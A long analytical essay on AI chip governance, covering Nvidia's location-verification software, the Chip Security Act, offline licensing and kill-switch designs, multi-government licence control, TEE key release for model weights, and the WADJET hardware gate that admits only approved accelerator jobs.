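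Fleet Intelligence depends on the operator to install its agent, keep it running and let it send data out of the facility. An operator who does nothing sends no evidence, and one who refuses to cooperate can uninstall the agent or block its traffic without stopping the GPUs from computing. Nvidia's release describes a tool that customers use to verify the location of their own products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

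A smuggler is unlikely to use the software to report that a chip is in Shenzhen. The verifier would instead see a chip that stops responding or never responds at all, and to notice this it needs a list of all the chips sold and their buyers. Brass and Aarne made this point in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and recommended combining delay-based checks with a central register of chips.

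A chip can also fail to respond for innocent reasons, such as being broken, stored as a spare or blocked by a badly configured firewall. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a second IAPS paper, says that delay-based checks reveal little about chips in shipping or storage. It suggests using these checks first, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper, but an operator could stage it or generate it with AI.

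Suppose 200 of the 10,000 chips in the example data centre (2%) are offline for repairs on any given day. Another 100 being smuggled to China would not stand out at first, but they would after a month or two, because they would still be offline after the repaired chips had returned. A verifier could require the operator to show an inspector any chip that has not responded for perhaps 30 days.

Such a rule would have made at least one alleged scheme harder. According to Tom's Hardware, US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The scheme allegedly used dummy server shells, with the real machines sent onward after inspections. An inspector who only counts boxes may miss an empty shell, but requiring each chip to sign a random number would expose it.

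In Nvidia's programme, the penalty for not reporting is commercial. A cloud company that expects to buy the next generation of chips has a strong reason to keep the agent running, but a shell company does not. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the institute, told Transformer that smuggled chips often pass through a firm in Malaysia or another third country. The firm imports them legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Cutting off its supply would come too late to stop the first shipment, though quickly noticing that the chips had stopped reporting might prevent a second.

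### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make location checks a legal duty rather than a term set by the seller. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster lead the House version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill. The House text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on covered chips (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025). An August 2025 amendment extended this to a year (House Rules Committee, 2025). Under the amendment, a chip would need such a mechanism before anyone exported it or transferred it within a foreign country.

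"Chip security mechanism" has a wider meaning than the phrase suggests. Another draft published by the House Rules Committee allows for software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, and gives examples:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved address;
- periodic certification by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiaries, that all the chips are accounted for, if the company keeps continuous and secure control of them;
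- ping-based location verification, another name for the delay method.

Under this wording, an American cloud company could comply in its foreign data centres without any chip answering a landmark server. This flexibility lowers the cost of the law, but the law might then do little to spread the technology.

Under the August 2025 amendment, the bill also imposes a notification requirement on export licence holders. According to a Reuters summary published in December 2026 by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, chipmakers would have to track their advanced processors and tell the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users.

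The bill does not require chips to stop working in the wrong place. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters, quotes a clause under which nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" these things, but the clause it quotes only stops the Commerce Department from demanding a kill switch under this law. A chipmaker could still build one, or Congress could require one later, and Foster himself has proposed operating licences for chips. As it stands, the bill would produce evidence about a chip's location and leave the response to investigators and courts.

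The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a location-verification bill in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which cites IEEE Spectrum. The Senate put the Chip Security Act into its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the act and two related measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

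According to Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on Thursday, 3 December, to include the three measures in the final defence package, the last approval the negotiators needed. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed very little. She describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so the broad definition seems to have survived. As of 5 December 2026, the Act is not law. Congress still has to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

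### Feasibility and cost

The sponsors argue that the technology exists but no one is required to use it. In a Reuters article that Foster has posted on his website, two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations said the company already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security.

In July 2025 two trade bodies, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. Transformer reports that they wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation and warned that the measures could cost too much and still miss their goals. Eastland mentions that an industry group that included Nvidia similarly called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

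That objection is harder to maintain now that Nvidia plans to require its own customers to use tracking software. But Nvidia has shown only that the software works for operators who install it. It is not yet known whether the software would catch an operator who tampers with it, so the trade bodies' request for testing was reasonable on that point.

Some critics also said that the 180-day timetable was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, answered that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key. If so, the change mostly involves software and firmware. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that it could take as little as six months.

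Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The institute's later estimate, reported by Transformer, was higher, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers costing about $25,000 each annually. The upper figure comes to $125 a year for each of the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers, which is small compared with a chip's price of tens of thousands of dollars. The estimate excludes the staff who would follow up on chips that stop responding, and they might well cost more than the servers.

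CSET considers the delay method and physical inspections the two leading options. According to a summary on its *export controls* page, its researchers found the delay method more cost-effective but concluded that the best system would probably also include a small number of inspections. Combining them makes sense because timing a reply costs almost nothing but cannot show why a server has not replied. An inspector can look inside that server, but cannot visit every data centre each month.

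According to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, industry executives also say that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups say it would give Chinese competitors more of the world market. How much it would deter buyers depends partly on whether they believe a tracked chip hides something worse than tracking.

### The dispute over backdoors

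TRT World reports that China's main cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia over whether location features could serve as backdoors, hidden ways for Americans to get into secure systems. Nvidia denied this and said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors, arguing that both would be bad ideas. When it introduced its fleet software, Nvidia told CNBC, in a report reposted by Vietnam Star, that neither it nor anyone else could use the software to disable a chip.

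Some American critics share the concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a way for the authorities to listen in, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw in the chip, and only one commercial phone included it. The Center also doubts that location checks would work reliably at scale.

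A delay check differs substantially from the Clipper chip, which was designed to give outsiders access to private conversations. The check only requires a GPU to sign a random number, which reveals the chip's identity and a rough upper limit on its distance. It requires no access to the customer's data and no power to stop the chip. Fleet Intelligence is more intrusive because its agent sends a steady stream of information about the customer's machines to an American company, but customers can read the agent's source code to see what it sends.

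They cannot do the same with most of the GPU's firmware, and attestation does not reassure a Chinese customer who suspects Nvidia itself or thinks Washington could pressure it. Nvidia's denial may well be true, but the customer cannot check it independently. This problem existed before anyone proposed location checks, and dropping the Chip Security Act would not solve it.

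## What happens when the operator declines to attest?

An Nvidia GPU computes just as fast if it never signs an attestation report. Engineers call a design fail-open if it keeps working when a check fails or never takes place, and fail-closed if it stops. Today's AI chips are fail-closed for firmware, which will not start without the maker's signature, but fail-open for attestation, since an operator can ignore every request for a report and still train a model.

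An operator who declines therefore gives the verifier only a reason for suspicion. Suppose the operator of the example data centre stops answering at 9 a.m. on a Monday and uses all 10,000 chips for training. The training run passes the limit of 10^24 operations shortly before 1 p.m. on Tuesday. Waiting 30 days before sending an inspector to look for a chip that has stopped responding may be reasonable when the verifier only needs to know where the chip is, but here it would leave time for 25 such runs.

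Refusing to attest has consequences for the operator only if someone withholds something the operator wants. That could be a secret, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights. It could also be the next shipment of chips, the legal right to buy them, or, if the chip needs permission to run, that permission.

### Withholding the next shipment

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that the company had visited a data centre in Malaysia in connection with Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Nvidia suspended shipments to the customer after the visitors were not allowed to open certain boxes, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. On 23 November, the US Commerce Department had added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them.

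These penalties were slow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, about a year before the listing. Neither penalty switches off a chip that a customer already has. Nvidia's influence is also largely indirect, because it sells mostly to computer makers, which build the chips into servers and resell them. Huang said the company sees very little of what happens after that.

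Nvidia is now using supply more deliberately. It announced that it will limit the types and quantities of chips it exports, adjust those limits over time, and require some foreign cloud companies to use location software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The export limits come too late to stop an operator that already owns 10,000 chips, because it can break the rule in the example by using them for only 28 hours.

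### Permission that runs out

The penalty for refusing can be built into the chip as a licence that expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, since an operator can block a stop command sent over the network by unplugging a cable. A chip with an expiring licence needs fresh permission from outside to keep running, so an operator who blocks all messages also blocks the permission.

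The usual name for this is offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version that works roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number that nobody can change, and stores the licensing authority's public key in memory that nobody can overwrite.
2. The authority writes a licence for one chip. It contains the chip's identity number, a serial number that goes up with every new licence, and an allowance, for example a number of operations. The authority signs the licence with its private key.
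3. The operator loads the licence onto the chip. The chip checks the signature, which rules out forgeries, and the identity number, which prevents the operator from using one licence on many chips. It also compares the serial number with that of the last licence it accepted, so that an old licence will not work again.
4. A meter on the chip subtracts from the allowance as the chip works.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another licence.

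The scheme is "offline" because the chip can check the signature without connecting to the authority. Somebody could bring the licence into the building on a memory stick. This matters because many leading AI developers want to isolate their most sensitive machines from the internet.

The meter could count almost anything related to use, including elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to and from memory. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute favours clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. They are easy to count, relatively hard to tamper with and roughly proportional to the operations a chip performs in training.

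A licence limited in days requires a clock that keeps running while the chip is unplugged and that the operator cannot set back. With a limit in operations, the chip only has to store the number remaining, but unused operations do not expire. If each new licence adds to the old allowance, an operator who runs the chips at half speed for a year builds up a reserve of six months' work at full speed. The authority could prevent this by making each new licence replace any unused allowance. With either kind of limit, the chip has to keep its records when it loses power, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that switching a chip off might create an opportunity to tamper with them.

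### Three designs on paper

Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed offline licensing for AI chips in 2024. According to Ansari, who reviewed their scheme, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal performance. A usage meter could be based on counters that Nvidia's H100 already has, with extra logic to enforce the licence's maximum. Kulp and colleagues noted that the scheme resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers buy licences to unlock certain features of Intel's processors.

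Intel's product shows that a chipmaker can sell hardware whose functions depend on a licence, and that customers will accept it. It is weaker evidence that licensing can restrain an unwilling operator. A customer who doesn't pay Intel only goes without an extra feature. An AI developer without a licence would lose nearly all use of chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and so would have a much stronger reason to look for a way to bypass the licensing.

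A fallback to 1% also leaves substantial computing power. The example data centre would still reach 10^24 operations in a little under four months, and one with 100,000 chips would need less than 12 days. A slowdown of that size would ruin a business with customers waiting for answers, but a strict limit on training requires a fallback much closer to zero.

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes halting the chip completely, using security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Every block has a public key wired permanently into the silicon, a random-number generator that supplies a nonce, and circuitry to check a signature. It also controls logic that the chip needs. When a block's allowance runs out, that logic halts, and the resulting faults make the chip useless. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

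An attacker gains little by disabling one block, because the chip has thousands. But having so many blocks could make the chip less reliable. If a block wrongly rejected a valid licence once in a million renewals, about 1% of chips would have at least one such failure at each renewal. That would be 100 of the 10,000 chips in the example, unless a second attempt succeeded. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage.

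Petrie and colleagues' flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which observes the chip's data and can block its work. The operating licence could cover everything the chip does or only particular actions, such as a very large training run. The guarantee processor could also block the chip unless the operator installed firmware updates at regular intervals, for example every three months. An operator who refused an update containing new rules would lose the use of the chip when the old rules expired.

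None of the three designs exists as a working AI chip. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated the off-switch or flexHEG designs or tested them against physical attacks. The parts that exist in silicon are the H100's fused key, secure boot and performance counters. A licensing scheme would still need a meter the operator cannot reset and a throttle the operator cannot bypass.

### How long a licence should last

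When an authority withdraws permission, the chip keeps working until its current licence runs out. The length of the licence therefore limits how much computing the operator can do after losing permission. N chips that each perform R operations a second, with T seconds left on their licences, can perform at most N × R × T more operations.

| Time left on the licences | Most that the 10,000 chips could do |
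|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^23 operations |
| 28 hours | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 7 days | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10^25 |

A 30-day licence permits 26 times the limit in the example, and more than twice the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If the authority renewed the chips' licences on different days, the average chip would have 15 days left when permission ended, which would cut the total to 1.3 × 10^25. To stay under 10^24, the authority would have to issue every chip a new licence about once a day. For this one data centre, that means about 3.65 million licences a year instead of about 120,000.

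A computer could easily sign this many licences. Delivering them reliably is harder, because a short licence leaves little time to fix mistakes. With one-day licences, a fault at the licensing authority on a Friday evening would idle the whole data centre by Saturday night. The authority could send each 30-day licence ten days early so that operators could survive a ten-day outage, but an operator could then hold up to 40 days of permission, and each day of this buffer would let a rule-breaker keep computing for another day.

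O'Gara and colleagues point out that a false alarm rate that looks tiny for one chip can disrupt a cluster of thousands. In the example, if one in a thousand daily renewals failed, ten chips would stop each day. Chips in a large training run constantly need one another's results, so one stopped chip can hold up the rest.

Long licences are easier to defend when only a few chips are involved. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a "missing chips problem", in which a government says it has lost some chips but secretly keeps them running. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 chips disappear just after they receive 30-day licences. They can perform 2.6 × 10^23 operations, about a quarter of the limit, before they stop, whereas chips that needed no licence could continue past the limit. The government would need to prove that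 it had issued no further licences to the missing chips, which Petrie and colleagues admit is harder than proving that it had issued one.

The same reasoning applies to chips smuggled through shell companies. If the chips needed a new licence every month, they would work for at most a month after sale unless the smugglers could keep renewing the licences or defeat the mechanism.

### Permission for what?

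A bare licence controls whether a chip computes and how much, but not what it computes, which is a serious limitation in the example. The operator is allowed to serve an approved model, and a busy service may need close to 2.6 × 10^25 operations a month. The operator could use the same allowance for 25 forbidden training runs. The authority cannot prevent this by reducing the allowance, because an allowance too small for a training run would also be too small for the service.

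Using different meters doesn't cleanly separate training from inference either. O'Gara and colleagues list traffic between chips as a sign of both distributed training and distributed inference (serving a model too large for one chip). A licence that restricted this traffic would hinder both.

The licence can still help enforce other checks. An authority could renew it only after the operator had supplied acceptable evidence about the previous period, such as attestation reports or inspection results. If an operator declined to attest, its licence would then expire within one term. This may be the best use for offline licensing, since it gives even an operator who needs no new chips or models a reason to supply evidence. It wouldn't make the evidence more accurate, however. If the reports don't reveal which server is training a forbidden model, the authority will renew that server's licence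 along with the others.

FlexHEGs could in principle be more selective, because the guarantee processor would receive some information about the work itself. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip without a valid licence could revert to a "baseline ruleset", a list of computations that it will always perform. The list might include anything that runs on a small, isolated cluster, and particular models that the authorities have signed as safe. The operator in the example could then serve its approved model without a licence and would apply for one only if it wanted to train. Outages would then do much less harm, because users would still get answers while the authority repaired its servers.

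Nobody can reliably revoke the baseline. An operator who likes the existing list has no reason to install a stricter one, so a loophole could last as long as the chip. People may also not discover that a model is dangerous until long after its release, and by then chips everywhere would have permanent permission to run it.

### Who holds the switch?

If one government issues the licences, it can shut down data centres in every country that buys the chips. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, and a political one that better engineering cannot remove. He points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a reactor remotely. A government that licenses each chip separately could also use that power against particular companies or critics within its own country.

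Petrie and colleagues answer that a licence could require the signatures of several governments. If k out of n governments have to sign, n − k + 1 of them can block a licence by refusing. With five governments and a threshold of three, any three can approve or block a licence. If all five must sign, each has a veto. If one signature is enough, no government can cut off the others, but each can license its own forbidden project.

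This works less well if the only signatories are the United States and China, the two rivals people usually have in mind. A threshold of two would let either country switch off the other's chips, and a threshold of one would let either exempt itself. A compromise would require other countries as signatories that both of them trust. Aarne and Petrie see possible value in a mutual veto, because a country that had fallen behind could use it to make the leader slow down or share its technology. But it is hard to see why the leader would agree unless it was very afraid of an unrestrained race.

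Shared control also brings back the problem of outages. A government may fail to sign because of a technical fault, a change of ministers or an unrelated dispute. Ansari found no prototype of such a system and no agreed answer to what should happen when a signatory does not respond. He rates multiparty control as speculative.

Location could provide a less selective way to restrict chips. A chip could enter a restricted mode unless it received a prompt reply from a trusted landmark server. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip could send its request anonymously, so that the server's owner could not single out one customer, and that it could accept replies from landmarks belonging to several countries. This would let governments restrict the chips throughout a region without singling out companies there.

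Nvidia objects that kill switches would be permanent flaws and a gift to hackers, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported. The objection applies most clearly to a chip that obeys a stop command, because anyone who stole the right key could stop every chip at once. An expiring licence has no such command, so someone who stole the authority's signing key could grant unlimited permission, which would defeat the scheme but leave the chips running. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to block renewals until the licences ran out, and a 30-day term would give the authority some time to recover. Nvidia's objection still applies to very short licences and to any flaw in the licence checker that engineers could not repair after manufacture.

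### Chips already sold

Existing chips don't need licences, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of such chips grows with every year of delay, so they put a high value on methods that could work on chips already in use. A firmware update could reach many of these chips, but an operator who plans to refuse attestation later can refuse to install it. The old firmware still has a valid signature from Nvidia, so secure boot alone would not reject it. Retrofitting therefore relies on the same pressure over supply and legal standing that licensing was meant to replace.

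New hardware avoids that problem but takes years to spread. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip needed a licence from some date, half the stock would need one after a year and 94% after four years. Older chips would quickly become a small share of the stock, but their number would fall only as they wore out or went out of use. An estimated 450,000 chips have already been smuggled to China, enough to fill the example data centre 45 times, and no later change to Nvidia's designs would affect them. Aarne and Petrie would register older chips and try to prevent anyone from stockpiling them in undeclared data centres, which means relying on inspectors and intelligence agencies.

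To judge whether there is enough time, Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into four groups: those governments could deploy now, those that need only engineering, those that still need research and development, and those that are speculative. He then compared this ranking with the needs of different kinds of agreement. A domestic regulator could do a good deal with cloud companies' records and checks on their customers, which are available now or nearly so. A treaty between states that distrust each other would depend much more on meters in the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches, all of which still need research. The mechanisms a treaty needs most are therefore largely the least mature, although inspections are an important exception because they suit treaties and could start today.

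Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. If chipmakers had started when he published in April 2026, they would have finished between late 2031 and spring 2034. He thinks the opportunity might close as early as 2032 or as late as 2036, as chip manufacturing spreads to more countries and developers learn to train models across scattered sites.

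These dates are uncertain. Ansari based the ratings on his own reading of published work, without a formal survey of experts, and a chipmaker may have made more progress in private. But even a rough estimate shows that an agreement signed in 2027 could not rely on licensed chips for its first several years. Ansari advises legislators to fund the research now and not to write laws that assume the mechanisms already exist.

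### Representative Foster's licensing bill

Bill Foster, the Chip Security Act's Democratic co-sponsor, wants to legislate sooner. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. The bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

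The Chip Security Act, by contrast, would not disable any chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a draft of the Act postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study and a review of how the first measures had worked. Foster's new bill would introduce the kind of measure that the draft postponed.

The bill's effect would depend heavily on what "before it could connect" means in practice. If a chip has to show a licence only when it first joins a network, an operator could pass that check once and then use the chip however it liked. If the licence expires, Congress or the Commerce Department will have to choose how long it lasts, which will determine how much computation an operator can carry out after losing permission. The bill would also have to deal with chips already running without a licence.

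Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could implement the tracking in the Chip Security Act. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Even if he is right, licensing requires more than tracking, which mostly needs a chip to sign messages with a key it already has. Licensing also needs a protected meter and a way to halt the chip. Ansari thinks that licences built on the security features of current chips are possible in the near term, but that licences able to resist a determined state still need research. An early law might therefore catch smugglers and companies unwilling to pay for an attack on the hardware, but have much less effect on a government willing to pay for one.

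## What does a check at job admission settle?

Foster's bill will create an admission check if it requires a chip to show a licence only before the chip connects to a network. Cloud companies and AI developers already use admission checks, and researchers have built or proposed others. These checks differ mainly in what someone other than the operator can withhold and whether the operator can start the job without it.

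| Admission check | Who can withhold what | Can the operator start the job anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a launch measurement | A user or verifier can withhold data, custom or network access | Yes, if the job doesn't need them |
| Key release | The key holder can withhold the key to a model's weights | Not with that model, but with any other |
| Approval of a whole job | An outside authority can withhold the sealed instructions | Not on an accelerator that takes work only through a gate |
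| Start-up with several signatures | Any required signatory can withhold its signature | Yes on today's chips, which don't ask for signatures |

### Accepting a launch measurement

Companies that offer private AI chat use a confidential virtual machine's signed launch measurement as an admission check. Gloria Z explains that the user's app checks this measurement and opens an encrypted channel only if it passes. An operator that ran unapproved software would receive no messages and soon lose its customers. A training run has no users who could withhold messages, so a rejected or missing measurement would not delay it.

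Even when the verifier's acceptance matters, the hash confirms only what it covers. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which heavily emphasised incomplete measurements. Suppose the approved serving program in the example data centre counts its own operations, but a setting outside the measured files can turn the counter off. The operator can then turn it off without changing the hash. Tinfoil, a company that runs models inside TEEs, closes part of this gap by putting a commitment to a configuration file in the kernel's command line, which the measurement covers. The first program to run then enforces the file's settings, collects the GPUs' reports and adds the results to the signed report.

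A verifier can make a similar mistake with the model itself. For example, if the rule for hashing the weights doesn't fix their order, two very different models could have the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function.

The verifier also has to know that the program it approved matches the source code that somebody reviewed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and an AI developer, warns that whoever compiles the program could add something that isn't in the source. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. A regulator could then compile the source and compare the result with the approved program. Without that step, an approved hash may only show that the operator is running what the developer built, which isn't enough if the developer is also under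 suspicion.

### Releasing the key to a model

Key release lets the verifier withhold access to a model. The operator receives the model's weights encrypted and can store or copy them freely, but cannot use them without a key that somebody else holds. The procedure, which combines the white paper's design with Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, is roughly as follows.

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights, sends them to the operator's data centre, and tells a key service which hardware, firmware and software may have the key.
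2. The operator boots a confidential virtual machine with the approved serving program, and the CPU measures it.
3. Software in the virtual machine obtains a nonce and collects signed reports from the CPU and GPU. It also creates a fresh pair of keys and includes the public one in the signed evidence.
4. The key service checks the evidence. It refuses if the evidence is stale, a hash is unexpected, someone has revoked a certificate, or the GPU is in an unapproved state.
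5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. The operator's own software carries the message but cannot read it, because the matching private key exists only inside the TEE.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, loads them onto the GPU and starts to answer requests.

Gloria Z points out that if the weights were loaded before the key holder accepted the report, they would sit for a time in a machine no outsider had checked.

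This procedure binds an operator who wants that particular model, and there is demand for such arrangements. Google offers its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centres, protected by Nvidia's confidential computing. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* reports that Dell and SpaceXAI protect proprietary weights on customers' premises in a similar way. The open-source software for key release on Nvidia's GPUs first became generally available in May 2026, according to Nvidia's *Reference Implementations*. The owner of a popular model could therefore require it to run only alongside, say, a program that keeps a signed usage log, and an operator who refused would be unable to decrypt the model and serve it.

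The operator can still terminate the job or refuse to schedule it, as Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges, but an operator who never runs the job doesn't break any rule about how to run the model.

### Who holds the key

The key service can run in one of three places, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic find a drawback in each. The most convenient is the model owner's account with the cloud company that hosts the model, but anyone who takes over an administrator's account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights without passing attestation. If the cloud company is the operator under suspicion, it would also hold the key that the check is meant to keep from it. The owner can instead run the service on its own machine, but must then secure the connection and write a verifier that makes no mistakes. The third option is to run the service inside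 the TEE so that the key never leaves it, which is harder to engineer.

For especially risky models, the white paper suggests keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a new server needs the weights. Somebody could then approve each start manually, and the log would show how many times the service had released the key.

*Tessera* (2026), a design for AI accelerators in small devices, does without a live key service. The developer prepares a message in advance for one device and one application:

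B = Encrypt(pk, k ‖ h)

Here pk is the device's public key, k is the key to the weights, h is a hash that identifies the permitted application, and ‖ joins k and h. Only the device's secure processor can open B, and it checks the application that requests the key against h. This suits a device with a poor connection, but the developer decides only once, before delivery. B contains no date or counter, so nothing in B would stop the device from using it again next year, after the developer had changed its mind.

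### An operator with its own weights

Key release cannot constrain an operator who already has usable weights. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, defines open-weight models as ones that third parties can download, run and adapt, and notes that they can do this without continuing to depend on a central provider. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. An operator can load any of them with confidential mode off, without contacting a key service.

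An operator that develops its own models is in the same position. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a model trained outside a TEE exists in unencrypted form before anyone prepares it for protected use. For the most dangerous models, they suggest either destroying the unencrypted copies or training inside a TEE from the start, so that even the developer never holds the weights. Training inside a TEE could in principle let key release restrain the developer too, but only if the developer agreed to this before the training run began, which a developer planning a forbidden run would not do.

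The forbidden run may not need a key, because training from scratch starts with random numbers that the operator can generate itself. In the example data centre, key release could ensure that the approved model ran only in approved software, while the same operator trained another model on the next row of servers.

### A gate that demands approval for every job

Stopping that second job requires an accelerator that won't start a job without approval, whatever weights the operator has. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes one built on a small scale and tests it in the clearest experiment so far on admission without the operator's help. The prototype runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. El-Hadedy assumes that once the system has started up, the operating system, the drivers and the application may all be hostile. This software is authorized to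 use the accelerator, so access control doesn't help. The accelerator has to check whether somebody approved this particular job and whether the software has already used that approval.

A processor normally starts an accelerator by writing numbers into its registers, small storage cells for its settings. El-Hadedy's accelerator, which multiplies matrices, takes 12 writes per job. They give the addresses of the input, weights and output, the matrix sizes, and some control settings, and the last write sets the start bit. An ordinary accelerator then runs whatever is in the registers.

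WADJET makes a gate the only route between the processor and the registers. A separate board, the authority, draws up the complete list of 12 writes. It encrypts the list and a sequence number with a key that the operating software doesn't have, and adds a tag that no longer matches if anyone changes a bit. The software passes this sealed job to the gate, which decrypts it into a holding area and checks the tag. The gate then checks that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted since the last restart, and records the number as used. After these steps, it writes the 12 values to the accelerator, with the start bit last. Because the gate records the number before the first write, the software cannot retry a job, even one that fails halfway.

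Authenticating each write separately is not enough, because genuine writes from two approved jobs can combine into a job that nobody approved. El-Hadedy tested this in a software model with 1,000 pairs of approved jobs, sending the first writes of one job followed by the remaining writes of the other, with the switch at each of the 11 possible points. The accelerator started an unapproved job in 8,000 of the 11,000 attempts. In the other 3,000, the mixture was identical to an approved job because the last few writes are always the same. Requiring consecutive numbers on the writes prevented the start, but some of the wrong values had already reached the registers. When the gate checked whole jobs, it released nothing in any of the 11,000 attempts.

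On the real chip, a 30-layer language model sent 210 approved jobs through the gate in each of 100 runs, and the gate released all 21,000. El-Hadedy also submitted 12,600 jobs with an altered tag, address, size or control setting, and 2,100 exact repeats of jobs that had already run. The gate released none of these 14,700, and it accepted a fresh approved job immediately after every rejection. He also proved that, for every possible sequence of inputs, the gate's design never issues a write unless the cipher circuit has reported a valid tag and the sequence number is new. To check that the proof could detect faults, he planted 12 in the design, one at a time, and the proof failed each time.

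A sealed job took about 13 microseconds to start, compared with 3 for a direct start. The extra 10 microseconds were 0.5% to 1.4% of the accelerator's running time. These figures exclude the time the authority needed to seal and deliver each job, which El-Hadedy did not measure.

### What the gate leaves open

This is strong evidence that hardware can restrict its own operating software to a list of approved jobs. It is weaker evidence that hardware could do so in a data centre, because the chip was small, the model was tiny by current standards, and the experiment excluded physical attacks, faults induced by an attacker, and leaks through side channels such as power consumption.

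The gate also depends on trusted control of its key, reset and configuration. On this family of chips, software on the processor can reset the programmable circuits or load a different design that leaves out the gate. El-Hadedy proposes keeping these functions in a protected part of the processor that ordinary software cannot reach. That would protect against a compromised driver, but an operator who controls the boot software and the building may control the protected part too. For a data-centre GPU, the manufacturer would probably have to build the gate into the silicon.

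Even then, the authority would fix where the accelerator reads and writes and how large the matrices are, but not which numbers are at those addresses. In the experiment the weights were fixed, and El-Hadedy checked their hashes, but the gate did not. An operator could put a different model of the same shape in the approved memory and run it with genuine approvals. The operator could perhaps train a model that way too, since training also consists largely of matrix multiplications. In one of El-Hadedy's tests, the accelerator's outputs went to a program that was updating a model's weights.

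### Earlier designs

Other researchers had already built checks on what an accelerator receives. El-Hadedy sorts the closest ones by whether they verify a whole task before it starts or only each message as it arrives.

In *Graviton*, Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) proposed changing the GPU's command processor, the component that receives work from the driver. The modified processor would accept groups of encrypted commands only from an application with the right key, and a counter would expose any that the driver had dropped, repeated or reordered. No such GPU existed, so they emulated the new hardware in software.

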